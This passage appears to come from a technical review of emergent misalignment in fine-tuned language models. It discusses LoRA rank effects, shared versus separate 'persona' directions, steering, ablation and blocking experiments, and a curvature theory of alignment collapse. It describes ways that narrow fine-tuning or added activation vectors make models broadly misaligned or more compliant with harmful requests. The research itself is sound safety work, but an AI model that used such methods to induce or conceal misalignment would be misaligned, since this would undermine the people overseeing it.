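The depth effect also appeared when the model was trained on a harmless task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on other kinds of text. But it didn't appear for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Models trained to be sycophantic about law or medicine were about equally sycophantic on other topics whether training changed the early or late layers.

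### Can all these results be true?

The results mostly agree where the experiments overlap. Drake and Eberstadt found similar misalignment rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and Mukherjee and colleagues found similar slopes. Drake and Eberstadt's 14-billion-parameter model showed little misalignment at any rank when fine-tuned on insecure code. The clearest effect of rank appeared only in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models fine-tuned on insecure code, a case that Mukherjee and colleagues did not test.

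The test questions also differ. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to give bad advice and then asked for advice on another topic. Drake and Eberstadt trained models to write code and then asked open-ended questions, so both the topic and the kind of request changed.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 harmful datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Misalignment spread more to prompts that shared the trained task than to prompts that shared the topic. Bad advice may therefore spread to other advice so easily that rank makes little difference. Spread from code to open-ended questions may depend more on how the model learned the task.

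We can use the probit relation to check roughly whether full fine-tuning on insecure code spreads less for the same amount of learning. In Drake and Eberstadt's first three seeds, the insecure share of coherent code was about 27% after LoRA and 20% after full fine-tuning. With a slope of 0.6, close to the one Mukherjee and colleagues found between medical advice and home repairs, this difference would lower the misalignment rate from 5.1% of all answers after LoRA to about 3.8% after full fine-tuning. The actual rate after full fine-tuning was only 0.5%.

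Among coherent prose answers, however, the same calculation predicts a fall from 6.8% to 5.1%. The actual rate was 3.4%, but it comes from only about 357 answers and has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 6%, so by this measure full fine-tuning could lie on the same line as LoRA.

This calculation uses a slope from experiments with advice, and some of the insecure code would also have appeared after training on secure code. It also assumes that the few answers the model gave in prose are typical of all its answers. But it shows that the raw rate can differ tenfold even when how far the learned behaviour spreads differs little or not at all.

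### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would apply Mukherjee and colleagues' method in the setting where Drake and Eberstadt found the effect. It would train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, and separately on bad medical advice, at ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. Using several learning rates and saving checkpoints often would produce, at each rank, models that had learned the task to very different degrees. Each condition would need more than a few seeds, because one in five of Drake and Eberstadt's rank-32 runs showed almost no effect.

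The researchers would then compare misalignment rates among models that write insecure code equally often, after subtracting the rate for models trained the same way on secure code. They would have to choose the misalignment questions in advance, and every model would have to answer them in prose.

One more condition would separate the effect of rank from the effects of LoRA's other features. After each step of full fine-tuning, the researchers could compute the total update to each weight matrix and keep only its r largest singular values. This would limit the rank without adding LoRA's two trained matrices or its scaling factor.

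If the constraint hypothesis is right, a lower rank will lead to more misalignment among models that have learned the same amount, under both LoRA and this truncated form of full fine-tuning. If only the LoRA models are more misaligned, the cause is more likely to be the way LoRA trains its factors than the limit on rank. If every model falls on the same line when misalignment is plotted against learning, rank affects misalignment only by changing how much the model learns. Even then, the looser version of the theory could be true, since it doesn't depend on a limit.

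## Is there one shared direction or several?

A limit on rank restricts how many directions an update can use, but it doesn't determine which ones, or whether different kinds of bad data lead to the same ones. In Qwen2.5 models, Nadaf found one structure common to four topics, while Drake and Eberstadt found that each training set has a largely separate direction.

### Estimating a persona direction

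A persona direction is usually the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned ones. If h̄ᵢ⁺ is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the misaligned answer to prompt i, and h̄ᵢ⁻ is the same average for the aligned answer, the direction is

v = (1/N) Σ (h̄ᵢ⁺ − h̄ᵢ⁻)

usually rescaled to length one. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use this form with pairs of answers to 50 prompts. When the answers don't come in pairs, one subtracts the two overall averages instead.

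The result, v, contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of answers. If the misaligned answers are shorter or mention money more often, v will partly represent length or money.

Nadaf avoids some of this by changing only the description of the speaker, from careful to reckless, so the difference can't come from the words of the answer. But this method measures only how the model represents the speaker, which may not be what changes when a fine-tuned model misbehaves. For each topic, he kept four directions that summarise 288 such differences, 12 at each of 24 layers. All the combinations of these directions form a four-dimensional subspace.

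### Why raw cosines mislead

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity. In a 5,120-dimensional residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero, so even 0.3 looks like strong agreement.

Real activations point in much more similar directions than random vectors do. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.75 between randomly chosen text activations in the middle layers of one model. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.997 for randomly sampled GPT-2 vectors.

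Part of this similarity comes from a large component that all activations share, and subtracting one mean from another removes it. But activations also vary far more along some directions than others, and subtraction doesn't correct for that. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along two others. One training set shifts them by (5, 1, 0) and another by (5, 0, 1). The raw cosine between the shifts is 0.96, but a shift of 5 along the first axis is only half a standard deviation, which an ordinary change of tone might also produce. In units of standard deviations, the shifts are (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0.20.

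Whitening makes this correction for all directions at once. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, multiplying every activation by Σ^(−1/2) gives them a variance of one in every direction. The cosine between two directions a and b then becomes

cos_w(a, b) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b / √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a · bᵀΣ⁻¹b)

Researchers have to estimate Σ from a limited number of activations. Some of the estimated variances are close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies noise. To reduce this problem, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), which estimates Σ from 600 activations, adds 0.001 to every diagonal entry before dividing. Drake and Eberstadt use a standard method that blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix.

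A whitened cosine can also mislead, though. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows that a change of coordinates can alter cosines without changing the network's function. Whitening also gives rarely used directions as much weight as heavily used ones, whatever later layers do with them. If later layers in the example read only the first axis, the two shifts have the same effect on behaviour, and the cosine of 0.96 is the better guide.

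### Evidence for a shared structure

Nadaf compares two four-dimensional subspaces by averaging the squared cosines of the four angles between them. The average of 0.513 given earlier is 657 times the level for random subspaces. The six pairs of topics range only from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sports.

Random subspaces are a weak baseline, however, because real activations don't spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions. Nadaf repeated the procedure with prompts that changed the writing style or the subject instead of the speaker's character. The style subspaces overlapped across topics at 0.801 and the subject subspaces at 0.455. Even the lower figure is about 580 times the random level, so most of the factor of 657 is not specific to personas.

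Style probably overlaps more because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine as in code. The persona structure could still be just a kind of style, so Nadaf merged the four subspaces of each type into an eight-dimensional core and compared the cores. The persona core overlapped with the style core at 0.182 and with the subject core at 0.097, whereas random cores would overlap at about 0.0016. The persona structure therefore has a stylistic part, but about 82% of it lies outside the style core.

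Separate fine-tunes also shift a model's activations in similar directions. Nadaf compared the shifts from three published LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On an index where 1 means the same direction, the shifts scored 0.90, while those from random adapters of matching size scored 0.11. The random adapters rule out similarities that any low-rank change would produce, but not those that any fine-tuning on advice would produce. Adapters trained on good advice would have been a stricter control.

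Soligo and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2025, also for fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. According to Nadaf, the misalignment directions from different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Soligo and colleagues called this a convergent representation, but acknowledged that misalignment might have a more complex structure with several dimensions.

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the models also share the components that produce the shift. They studied attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that move information between tokens, in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this turned the residual stream towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three models,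 whereas random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average.

They then replaced each fine-tuned model's top five heads with the original model's versions and had it answer questions. The table gives the share of all answers that were misaligned, using a stricter coherence threshold of 70.

| Training data | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
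| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads are also partly interchangeable between models. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the three shared heads of one fine-tuned model with those of another, the new heads restored on average 59 to 119% of the original heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers. These tests used only nine prompts. The medical model also wrote all the answers that defined the directions, which may make the three models look more alike than they are.

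### Evidence for separate directions

The models in Nadaf's comparison and in Haseeb and Tahir's experiment were all fine-tuned on advice. Li and colleagues found that the directions no longer agree when the format of the data changes. In OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average raw cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04.

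They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This produced a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the direction from medical advice. When they rewrote the same preferences as code, the similarity fell to −0.12. The content was unchanged, so the format must have caused the drop. This fits the earlier finding by Askin and colleagues, which they also confirmed on synthetic data, that how far misalignment spreads depends more on the task than on the topic.

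After whitening the activations, Drake and Eberstadt found little overlap even among the directions for advice datasets. They estimated a direction for each of four training sets in Qwen2.5-32B and compared the directions in the shared base model.

| Pair of training sets | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code and medical advice | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial advice | 0.12 |
| Insecure code and sports advice | 0.11 |
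| Medical and sports advice | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports advice | 0.04 |
| Insecure code and financial advice | 0.03 |

Runs on insecure code with different random seeds gave cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so the low values between training sets aren't due only to differences between runs. The raw cosine between financial and sports advice was 0.57, which suggests that uneven spread accounts for most of their apparent similarity. Whitening also reduced the similarity between the insecure-code directions of the base and instruct models, from about 0.80 to 0.31.

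Each direction came from only 38 to 177 misaligned answers, but estimates from two halves of the answers agreed, with a reliability of about 0.98. The choice of seed matters more. The overlap between the code and medical advice directions ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 across seeds, and the ranking of the five weaker pairs by overlap isn't reliable.

The training method also differed. The code direction came from a LoRA model, and the other three came from fully fine-tuned models. If this had shaped the result, the three advice directions should have resembled one another most, but the strongest overlap is between code and medical advice. This overlap is also hard to reconcile with the near-zero cosine that Li and colleagues found for the same two kinds of data. The studies used different models and measures, so it isn't clear which pairs of training sets are alike.

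All four directions came from answers to the same eight questions, which could make them look more similar than they are. Drake and Eberstadt also built directions from the training texts instead of the answers. These had whitened cosines of only −0.05 to 0.14 with the original code direction, and none of them caused more misalignment than a random direction of the same length.

### Adding a direction

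Two directions can look similar without having the same effect, and a direction that separates good answers from bad ones may have no effect. Drake and Eberstadt therefore took insecure-code directions from some models and added them to others that shared only their pretraining. They added a direction from a fine-tuned instruct model to the raw base model, and one from a fine-tuned base model to an instruct model trained on secure code.

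Across three seeds, the transplanted directions produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. A fourth seed had produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction. The effect on the base model also appeared on 20 questions not used to find the direction, where 6.3% of answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% with nothing added. The effects are small, but the recipient never received the fine-tuning that produced the direction.

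The insecure-code direction had no effect on the original instruct model, which gave no misaligned answers out of 800. Drake and Eberstadt built a different vector in that model without any misalignment data, and it raised the rate of misaligned answers to 11.5% at the same length. This vector also misaligned the base model and the secure-code model. Its whitened cosine with the insecure-code direction was only 0.07 to 0.17 (0.35 to 0.55 raw), so two directions with little in common can each cause broad misalignment. The sparse-autoencoder experiments also support this conclusion, since several different features could each misalign a model.

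Nadaf obtained a much larger effect in his 14-billion-parameter model. He extracted the persona subspace before any fine-tuning, then added directions from it at three layers. As he increased the strength, the misalignment rate rose from zero to 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A model fine-tuned on bad advice reached 27.7% on the same questions, and a random vector of the same length caused no misalignment. As with the sparse-autoencoder features, this doesn't show that fine-tuning uses the same directions.

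### Removing a direction

Removing a direction tests whether a misaligned model depends on it. If the direction is a vector v of length one, the operation replaces each activation h with h − (v·h)v, so later layers receive no component along v.

Drake and Eberstadt tried removing directions from a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction in the most effective group of layers reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% of all answers to the eight questions, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing the insecure-code direction didn't reduce misalignment, and neither did removing the vector that was enough to cause it when added to the original instruct model.

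Li and colleagues found a sharper contrast in an OLMo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing a direction derived from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%.

Soligo and colleagues had more success applying one direction across datasets. According to Nadaf, removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data cut their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

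Removing a shared subspace can leave much of the misalignment in place. When Nadaf removed his persona subspace at three layers of an already fine-tuned model, misalignment fell by only 36% (95% interval 17 to 52%). The model may have other ways of producing the behaviour, or three layers may not be enough.

### How both pictures can hold

These results are compatible if each training set's direction combines a shared part with a part of its own. Suppose the directions for two training sets are

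d₁ = √c s + √(1−c) p₁ and d₂ = √c s + √(1−c) p₂

where s is shared, p₁ and p₂ are specific to each training set, and all three have length one and are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between d₁ and d₂ is then c.

If fine-tuning has shifted a model along d₁, removing d₂ eliminates only a fraction c of the shift along s and leaves p₁ untouched. With c = 0.8, as among the models of Soligo and colleagues, 80% of the shared part disappears, roughly in line with the reductions they reported. With c near zero, as for advice and code in OLMo, removing d₂ should do almost nothing. The raw cosine is the relevant one because the removal is done in the model's own coordinates. This simple account doesn't explain why misalignment more than tripled in OLMo.

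Adding a direction can work with less overlap than removing one requires. Adding d₂ moves the model by √c along s. If c = 0.1, that is a movement of 0.32, while removing d₂ takes away only 10% of an existing shift along s. An experimenter can also scale up d₂ when adding it, but not when removing it. Transplanting a direction from one model to another can therefore succeed even when removal fails, as long as the models' directions overlap slightly.

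The overlap Nadaf reports between topics is also compatible with separate directions, because the measure compares whole subspaces. Two training sets could fully share a four-dimensional subspace and still move a model along perpendicular directions within it, with a cosine of zero.

The index of 0.90 is harder to reconcile with the whitened values because it compares single directions for the same three advice datasets. Drake and Eberstadt studied a larger model and took their advice directions from full fine-tuning, while Nadaf's models were all LoRA fine-tunes of one checkpoint. Whitening the activation shifts of those three models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

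### What this means for the low-rank explanation

A single shared direction would fit the low-rank explanation best. A low-rank update can change the model in only a few directions, so fine-tuning on insecure code and on bad medical advice would both shift it along the same direction, one that makes many kinds of bad answers more probable.

The low-rank explanation requires each training set's direction to affect many topics, but the direction can differ between training sets. For example, a rank-one update from training on insecure code could follow a direction that no other training set produces and still change the model's answers about marriage or money.

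Low rank explains less if a model has many directions that each cause broad misalignment. An unrestricted update could also easily move along one of them, and the broad change in behaviour would come mainly from how the pretrained model uses those directions. Low rank would then matter only if it made training more likely to move along such a direction than to make a narrow change.

The direction an update writes to may also differ from the persona direction. Nadaf reports that in a rank-one adapter studied by Soligo and colleagues, the cosine between the two was 0.04. Their effects became more alike as later layers processed them, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. A low-rank update can therefore cause misalignment even when the direction it writes to is almost perpendicular to the one researchers later find in the activations.

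## Does training work by moving along the persona direction?

Adding a persona direction to a model's activations can make the model misaligned. Steering can also undo misalignment. Vetter and colleagues steered a single feature in misaligned models and brought them back to near their original rates of misalignment. But neither result shows that fine-tuning works by moving the model along such a direction.

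The simple low-rank account depends on the stronger claim. If training can use only a few directions and settles on the persona direction, the first gradients should point towards it, the finished model should have moved along it, and blocking it during training should prevent broad misalignment. Testing these predictions is the most direct way to check the account, because each concerns the path training takes.

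### The first training step

Nadaf calculated Adam's first step for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 64 examples of each kind of training data. He measured its effect on a misalignment margin, averaged over questions unrelated to the training data:

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

The table gives the cosine between each step and the direction in weight space that raises M fastest. A positive cosine means the step makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones.

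| Data used for the step | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code with an educational reason | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed | 0.0317 |
| Random step | 0.000003 |

The small advantage of insecure code over its educational version appeared on 69% of the 75 questions, which is too consistent to be chance. The apparent reason for writing the code therefore matters from the first step.

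However, the push that all the datasets share is much larger, and scrambled data produces the largest push. Nadaf doesn't know what causes this shared push. It can't be enough to misalign a model, because the model he trained on a harmless mixture of four topics gave misaligned answers only 1.0% of the time. The first step therefore offers little support for the low-rank account.

The first step also predicts which questions training will affect. Across the 75 questions, its effect on the margin correlated at about 0.78 with the change after actual training. Most of that change came early. With insecure code, the margin had risen by 37.4 nats at step 20 and by 39.5 at step 375. But the margin rose almost as much in the educational runs, by 35.0 nats, and the first step on either dataset predicted the other's results nearly as well as its own. The measurement therefore identifies questions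 on which the margin moves easily, whatever the training data.

The complete updates of three misaligned models align much less with the direction that raises the margin than these first steps do, with cosines of only 0.0028 to 0.0037. The comparison isn't exact because those models were trained on advice rather than code, but the direction that raises the margin fastest at the start seems to be a poor predictor of the complete update.

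### How far the finished models moved

Drake and Eberstadt measured activations instead of weights at the end of training. For versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on insecure code, they calculated the cosine between each model's average activation shift and their persona direction. It was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. Misalignment fell in the same order, as the low-rank account predicts.

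But even with a cosine of 0.17, only about 3% of the shift's squared length lies along the persona direction. The signs also depend on the text used for the measurement. The researchers first used the same answers from which they had estimated the direction. On 200 independent answers, the LoRA models had moved slightly away from the persona too, with cosines of −0.03 to −0.08. Full fine-tuning still had the lowest cosine, at −0.21.

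Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona with both insecure and secure code. Over four seeds, the average cosine was −0.073 with insecure code and −0.065 with secure code. In one LoRA run, the model moved further towards the persona than its secure-code counterpart did, yet gave misaligned answers only 0.12% of the time. Across these models, movement along this direction tends to accompany misalignment, but one can occur without the other.

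### Blocking the persona in the activations

A more direct test is to make the direction unavailable during training. Nadaf did this while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice. He used the persona subspace that he had extracted before any fine-tuning, with at most four dimensions per layer. At layers 18, 24 and 30, he replaced each activation h with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace. The gradients passing back to earlier layers also lost their component along it. He removed the block before evaluating the model.

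The block reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7%, averaged over 83 questions, to zero in 2,100 answers. Blocking a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%. The block also worked on sports advice, and it still worked after a second pass over the data, when the rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training. With the penalty in *BLOCK-EM*, by contrast, misalignment returned with further training.

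However, the model also stopped giving bad financial advice. On the training topic, the share of answers showing the trained behaviour fell from 90.2% to 0.0%. Both rates come from the same alignment score with different cutoffs, so anything that raises the scores of all answers will lower both. The block may have stopped the behaviour from spreading, or it may have stopped the model from representing a bad adviser at all. Nadaf did not run the test that could distinguish these explanations. His random subspace also carries a much smaller share of the model's normal activations than the persona subspace does, so blocking it was a weaker intervention.

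Drake and Eberstadt found a cleaner separation with insecure code. They blocked their single persona direction in a group of late layers throughout rank-32 LoRA training, then removed the block for evaluation. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6% of all answers, while blocking a random direction left it at 4.4%. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. Over three seeds, 0.8 to 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned after training with the persona direction blocked, compared with 5.1 to 10.0% with a random direction blocked. Casademunt and colleagues had already reported a roughly tenfold reduction from a similar method on the code-specialised version of the model.

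These results support the low-rank account's claim that training on insecure code uses the persona, but they undermine its explanation of why. The adapter had rank 32 whether or not the persona was blocked, and it learned nearly as much insecure code with the block. The limit of 32 directions per matrix therefore didn't force the model to become misaligned. At most, it made learning insecure code easier with the persona than without it.

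When a model is trained on openly bad advice, there may be no easy narrow solution that avoids the persona. If one had existed in Nadaf's experiment, blocking the persona should have led training to it, and the model would have given bad advice only about money. The model gave no bad advice, although the measurement problem makes this result less certain.

### Blocking it in the weights

If training works by writing along the persona directions, preventing the weights from doing so should also prevent misalignment. Nadaf tested this with adapters on the matrices that write to the residual stream. In LoRA, the columns of B determine where an update can write. At every step he removed the persona component from the gradient of B:

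∇B → (I − UUᵀ)∇B

Here, the columns of U span the persona subspaces from all three layers, up to 12 dimensions in total. Misalignment was essentially unchanged, at 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it. The model still learned the narrow behaviour as well as before.

A hypothetical example shows how both of his results can hold. Suppose an adapter writes along a direction w, and a later frozen layer turns movement along w into movement along the persona direction p. Preventing the adapter from writing along p would change nothing, because it writes along w instead. Removing p from the activations would still stop the effect, because the effect depends on p from that later layer onward.

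Nadaf also tried the opposite filter, which kept only the persona component of each gradient. Training could then only teach the model to write along at most 12 directions, which cause misalignment when added to its activations. If training normally worked by moving along these directions, the filter should have preserved the effect. Instead, misalignment fell to 11.5% and the narrow behaviour to 50.7%. Writing directly to the persona can misalign the model, but ordinary training evidently changes the model in other, more effective ways.

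The finished weight updates also suggest that training doesn't work mainly by moving along the persona direction. The persona component made up only 0.3% of one published model's weight change, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment selectively in any of the three models tested. In another test, Nadaf edited the writing matrices in three layers of the original model so that they could no longer output to the persona subspace. When he extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the original one, which other layers could still write to.

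Training might still write along a few shared directions other than the persona directions. To test this, Nadaf combined the strongest output directions from the updates of three misaligned models into an eight-dimensional "write core", then blocked a new fine-tune from writing into it. The misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, based on about 700 answers each. The log-probability margin fell by 0.541, compared with 0.149 when he blocked a random subspace. The write core seems to contribute a little, but training produced most of the misalignment without it.

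A simple low-rank account can explain an update that writes to directions other than the persona direction, as long as only a few directions are available. It has more difficulty explaining why a model remains almost as misaligned after losing the eight output directions that earlier fine-tunes shared most strongly.

### Steering during training

Drake and Eberstadt tried to reduce misalignment by subtracting the persona vector from the activations while fully fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, but misalignment rose. The table gives shares of all answers to the eight standard questions, averaged over three seeds.

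| Model | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Steering along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% (range) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The increase appeared in every seed at both model sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it also grew with steering strength. In one seed, the rate rose from 24.0% to 37.8% at half strength and 51.2% at full strength.

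Their explanation is that training compensates for the steering. In a small invented model of this, a is the amount by which fine-tuning moves the activations along the persona direction, and z is the amount that later layers receive. The training loss is ½(1 − z)², which is lowest at z = 1. The table shows where gradient descent ends if a starts at zero and the steering strength is 0.5.

| Intervention during training | What later layers receive | Final value of a |
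|---|---|---|
| None | a | 1 |
| Steering away | a − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Steering towards | a + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Projection | 0 | 0 |

Once the steering stops, the model that trained against it has moved too far. Under projection, changing *a* doesn't affect the loss, so the model has nothing to compensate for. This explains how projection can reduce misalignment while steering in apparently the same direction increases it.

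Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the outcome depends on the data. In their view, the persona is a shortcut for insecure code, so removing it helps. For bad medical advice, it is one part of a distributed solution, so pushing against it backfires. Nadaf attributes the difference to the operation, and his result supports this, because projection worked on openly bad financial advice. The invented model also overshoots with only one direction, so the overshoot alone isn't evidence of a distributed solution.

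When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 32B model towards the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code, 0.50% of its answers were misaligned, the same as without steering. Steering along a random direction gave 0.58%. They conclude that pushing a model along the persona direction during training isn't enough to make it misaligned. But the invented model also predicts no increase here, because steering already provides some of the movement that training would otherwise produce by changing the weights. The rate without steering was already near zero, so a reduction would not have been visible.

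The informative result is therefore the medical one, which shows that training on bad medical advice depends on the persona direction even under full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit rank. This supports the view that the persona is part of the mechanism, but it is evidence against the idea that training uses the persona because rank is limited.

### Truncating the update

A looser low-rank account could still hold if gradient descent, on its own, had produced an update whose important part was low-rank. The truncation test on bad medical advice is evidence against this, because misalignment returned only gradually as Drake and Eberstadt kept more directions. When they truncated an update from good medical advice in the same way, they found almost no misalignment, so the gradual rise isn't a side effect of truncation.

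Truncation keeps the directions with the largest singular values, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter for behaviour. If an update had a singular value of 3 for answer format and 1 for the persona, keeping one direction would discard the persona. But if the persona occupied a single direction that ranked the same by singular value in every matrix, misalignment should have jumped when that direction was included. A gradual rise suggests that the effect is spread over many directions, or that its direction ranks differently in different matrices.

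Low-rank solutions to this kind of task exist. In a smaller Qwen model, Mukherjee and colleagues found that, for the same amount of learning, bad medical advice carried over to other topics about equally well at every rank from 1 upwards. Full fine-tuning could have reached a similar solution, but its final update needed many directions. This is some of the best evidence against an implicit bias towards low rank in this setting, though it comes from a single training run.

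Drake and Eberstadt found no low-rank persona change hidden in the full fine-tuning update for insecure code. They truncated the update to test whether a few strong directions moved the model towards the persona while many weaker changes cancelled the effect. The truncated updates never produced more than about 1.5% misalignment, and truncated updates from secure code produced nearly as much. The strongest direction in each matrix moved the activations away from the persona, with a cosine of −0.12, as did the full update, with a cosine of −0.08. On the same text, a rank-32 LoRA adapter moved them towards the persona, with a cosine of +0.14.

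### Curvature along the persona directions

Training might also favour the persona because of the shape of the loss around the original model. Nadaf's search for a flat direction, which found none, tested one version of this idea. Ordinary training loss is awkward for this purpose because a model's weights don't sit exactly at its minimum. He instead measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved from their original values, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This is zero at the starting weights and can't be negative anywhere. For a small movement ε along some direction in the weights, it grows approximately as

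D(ε) ≈ c ε^β

With β = 2, doubling the movement quadruples the change in predictions. A larger β would mean the direction is unusually flat near the start.

Nadaf estimated the exponent β as 2.001 along the eight directions of the write core and 2.002 along random ones. His fitting method returned 4 for an artificial curve with exponent 4, so it could have detected a flat direction. The roughly sevenfold difference in total curvature comes from the constant c, not from β.

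The extra curvature was also uneven. Nadaf measured its concentration with the participation ratio,

(Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ²

where eᵢ is the curvature along direction i. This equals 8 when all eight curvatures are the same and 1 when a single direction has all the curvature. It was 3.55 for the write core and 7.12 for the random directions. The stiffest direction in the write core had about 21 times the curvature of the flattest.

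Training on narrow data doesn't penalise changed predictions on other text, so high curvature along the persona directions needn't stop training from moving along them. The high curvature may also help to explain why small components along these directions matter, since a movement along the write core changes predictions about seven times as much as a movement of the same size in a random direction.

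This doesn't establish that personas are special, because the write core comes from directions that fine-tuning had already used, and fine-tuning may generally use stiff directions. A write core from harmless fine-tunes would have tested that possibility, but Nadaf didn't build one. He also didn't measure how much the write core overlaps with the activation subspace he blocked.

### The theory of alignment collapse

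High curvature in a few directions is also the starting point of a theory that Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, proposed to explain why even harmless fine-tuning can damage a model's safety. They treat a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, as a set of ideal answers, and assume that the original model already gives those answers with the ideal probabilities. A small weight change Δθ then reduces the skill by about

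½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sharply the model's answers change in each direction.

If only d of n weight directions were sensitive, a random update would put just d/n of its squared length into them. For 100 directions among 1.7 billion weights, that is one part in 17 million. Harmless fine-tuning should then be safe, and the theory is meant to explain why it often isn't. It has three conditions:

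- The skill is fragile in a small subspace, where F has d eigenvalues of at least λ, while its other eigenvalues are close to zero.
- The first fine-tuning gradient g is almost perpendicular to this subspace, with a component of at most ε inside it.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path into the subspace. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss, then Hg has a substantial component there, whose size Springer and colleagues call γ.

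Under gradient flow, the weights after a short time t have moved by

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

Movement into the sensitive subspace comes mainly from the second term, so it grows as t². The damage depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

For example, let x measure progress on the task and y movement in a sensitive direction, with the invented fine-tuning loss

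L = ½(x − 1)² + ½y² − ½xy

At the start, x and y are both zero, and so is the slope along y. As x grows, the last term means that increasing y lowers the loss. Early in training, x is about t and y is about t²/4. Gradient descent eventually reaches x = 4/3 and y = 2/3, so the solution includes movement along y even though the slope in that direction was zero at the first step.

This could help explain the late onset that Schreiber and Goldstein observed, where models learned most of the insecure-code task before misalignment became detectable. The persona might start to reduce the loss only after the model had learned something about the task. But the fourth-power law holds only near the starting weights, and a model that has learned 93% of a task may be well beyond that region. If the initial overlap ε isn't exactly zero, the theorem's lower bound is uninformative until t exceeds about 2ε/γ.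 If the approximation is no longer accurate by then, there is no fourth-power phase.

The first-step measurements fit the theory poorly. Nadaf's margin already had a nonzero slope along the first step, and most of its increase came within 20 steps, with no sign of later acceleration. Springer and colleagues allow for training that overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start, which makes damage grow as t². But even this case assumes the model begins at its best for the skill, where the slope is zero. The comparison is indirect, since the margin isn't one of the skills they consider and Adam doesn't follow gradient flow.

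Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They estimated F from gradients on 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and found a few dominant eigenvalues. But if each answer contributed one gradient, the estimate could have had at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues anyway. They also calculated how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. Under full fine-tuning, updates from bad medical and risky financial advice overlapped about as much as updates from openly harmful data, and more than updates from ordinary data. Under LoRA, the overlap was not clearly related to harmfulness. They did not calculate γ, which would have taken too much compute, or report a fit to the fourth-power law.

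They also measured compliance with harmful requests rather than emergent misalignment. A judge rated the harmfulness of answers to 520 such requests from 1 to 5. In the original insecure-code experiment, a model trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned in the way the insecure-code model did. Training Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA on just 100 maths problems raised its harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63, not far below the 3.92 it reached after training on bad medical advice.

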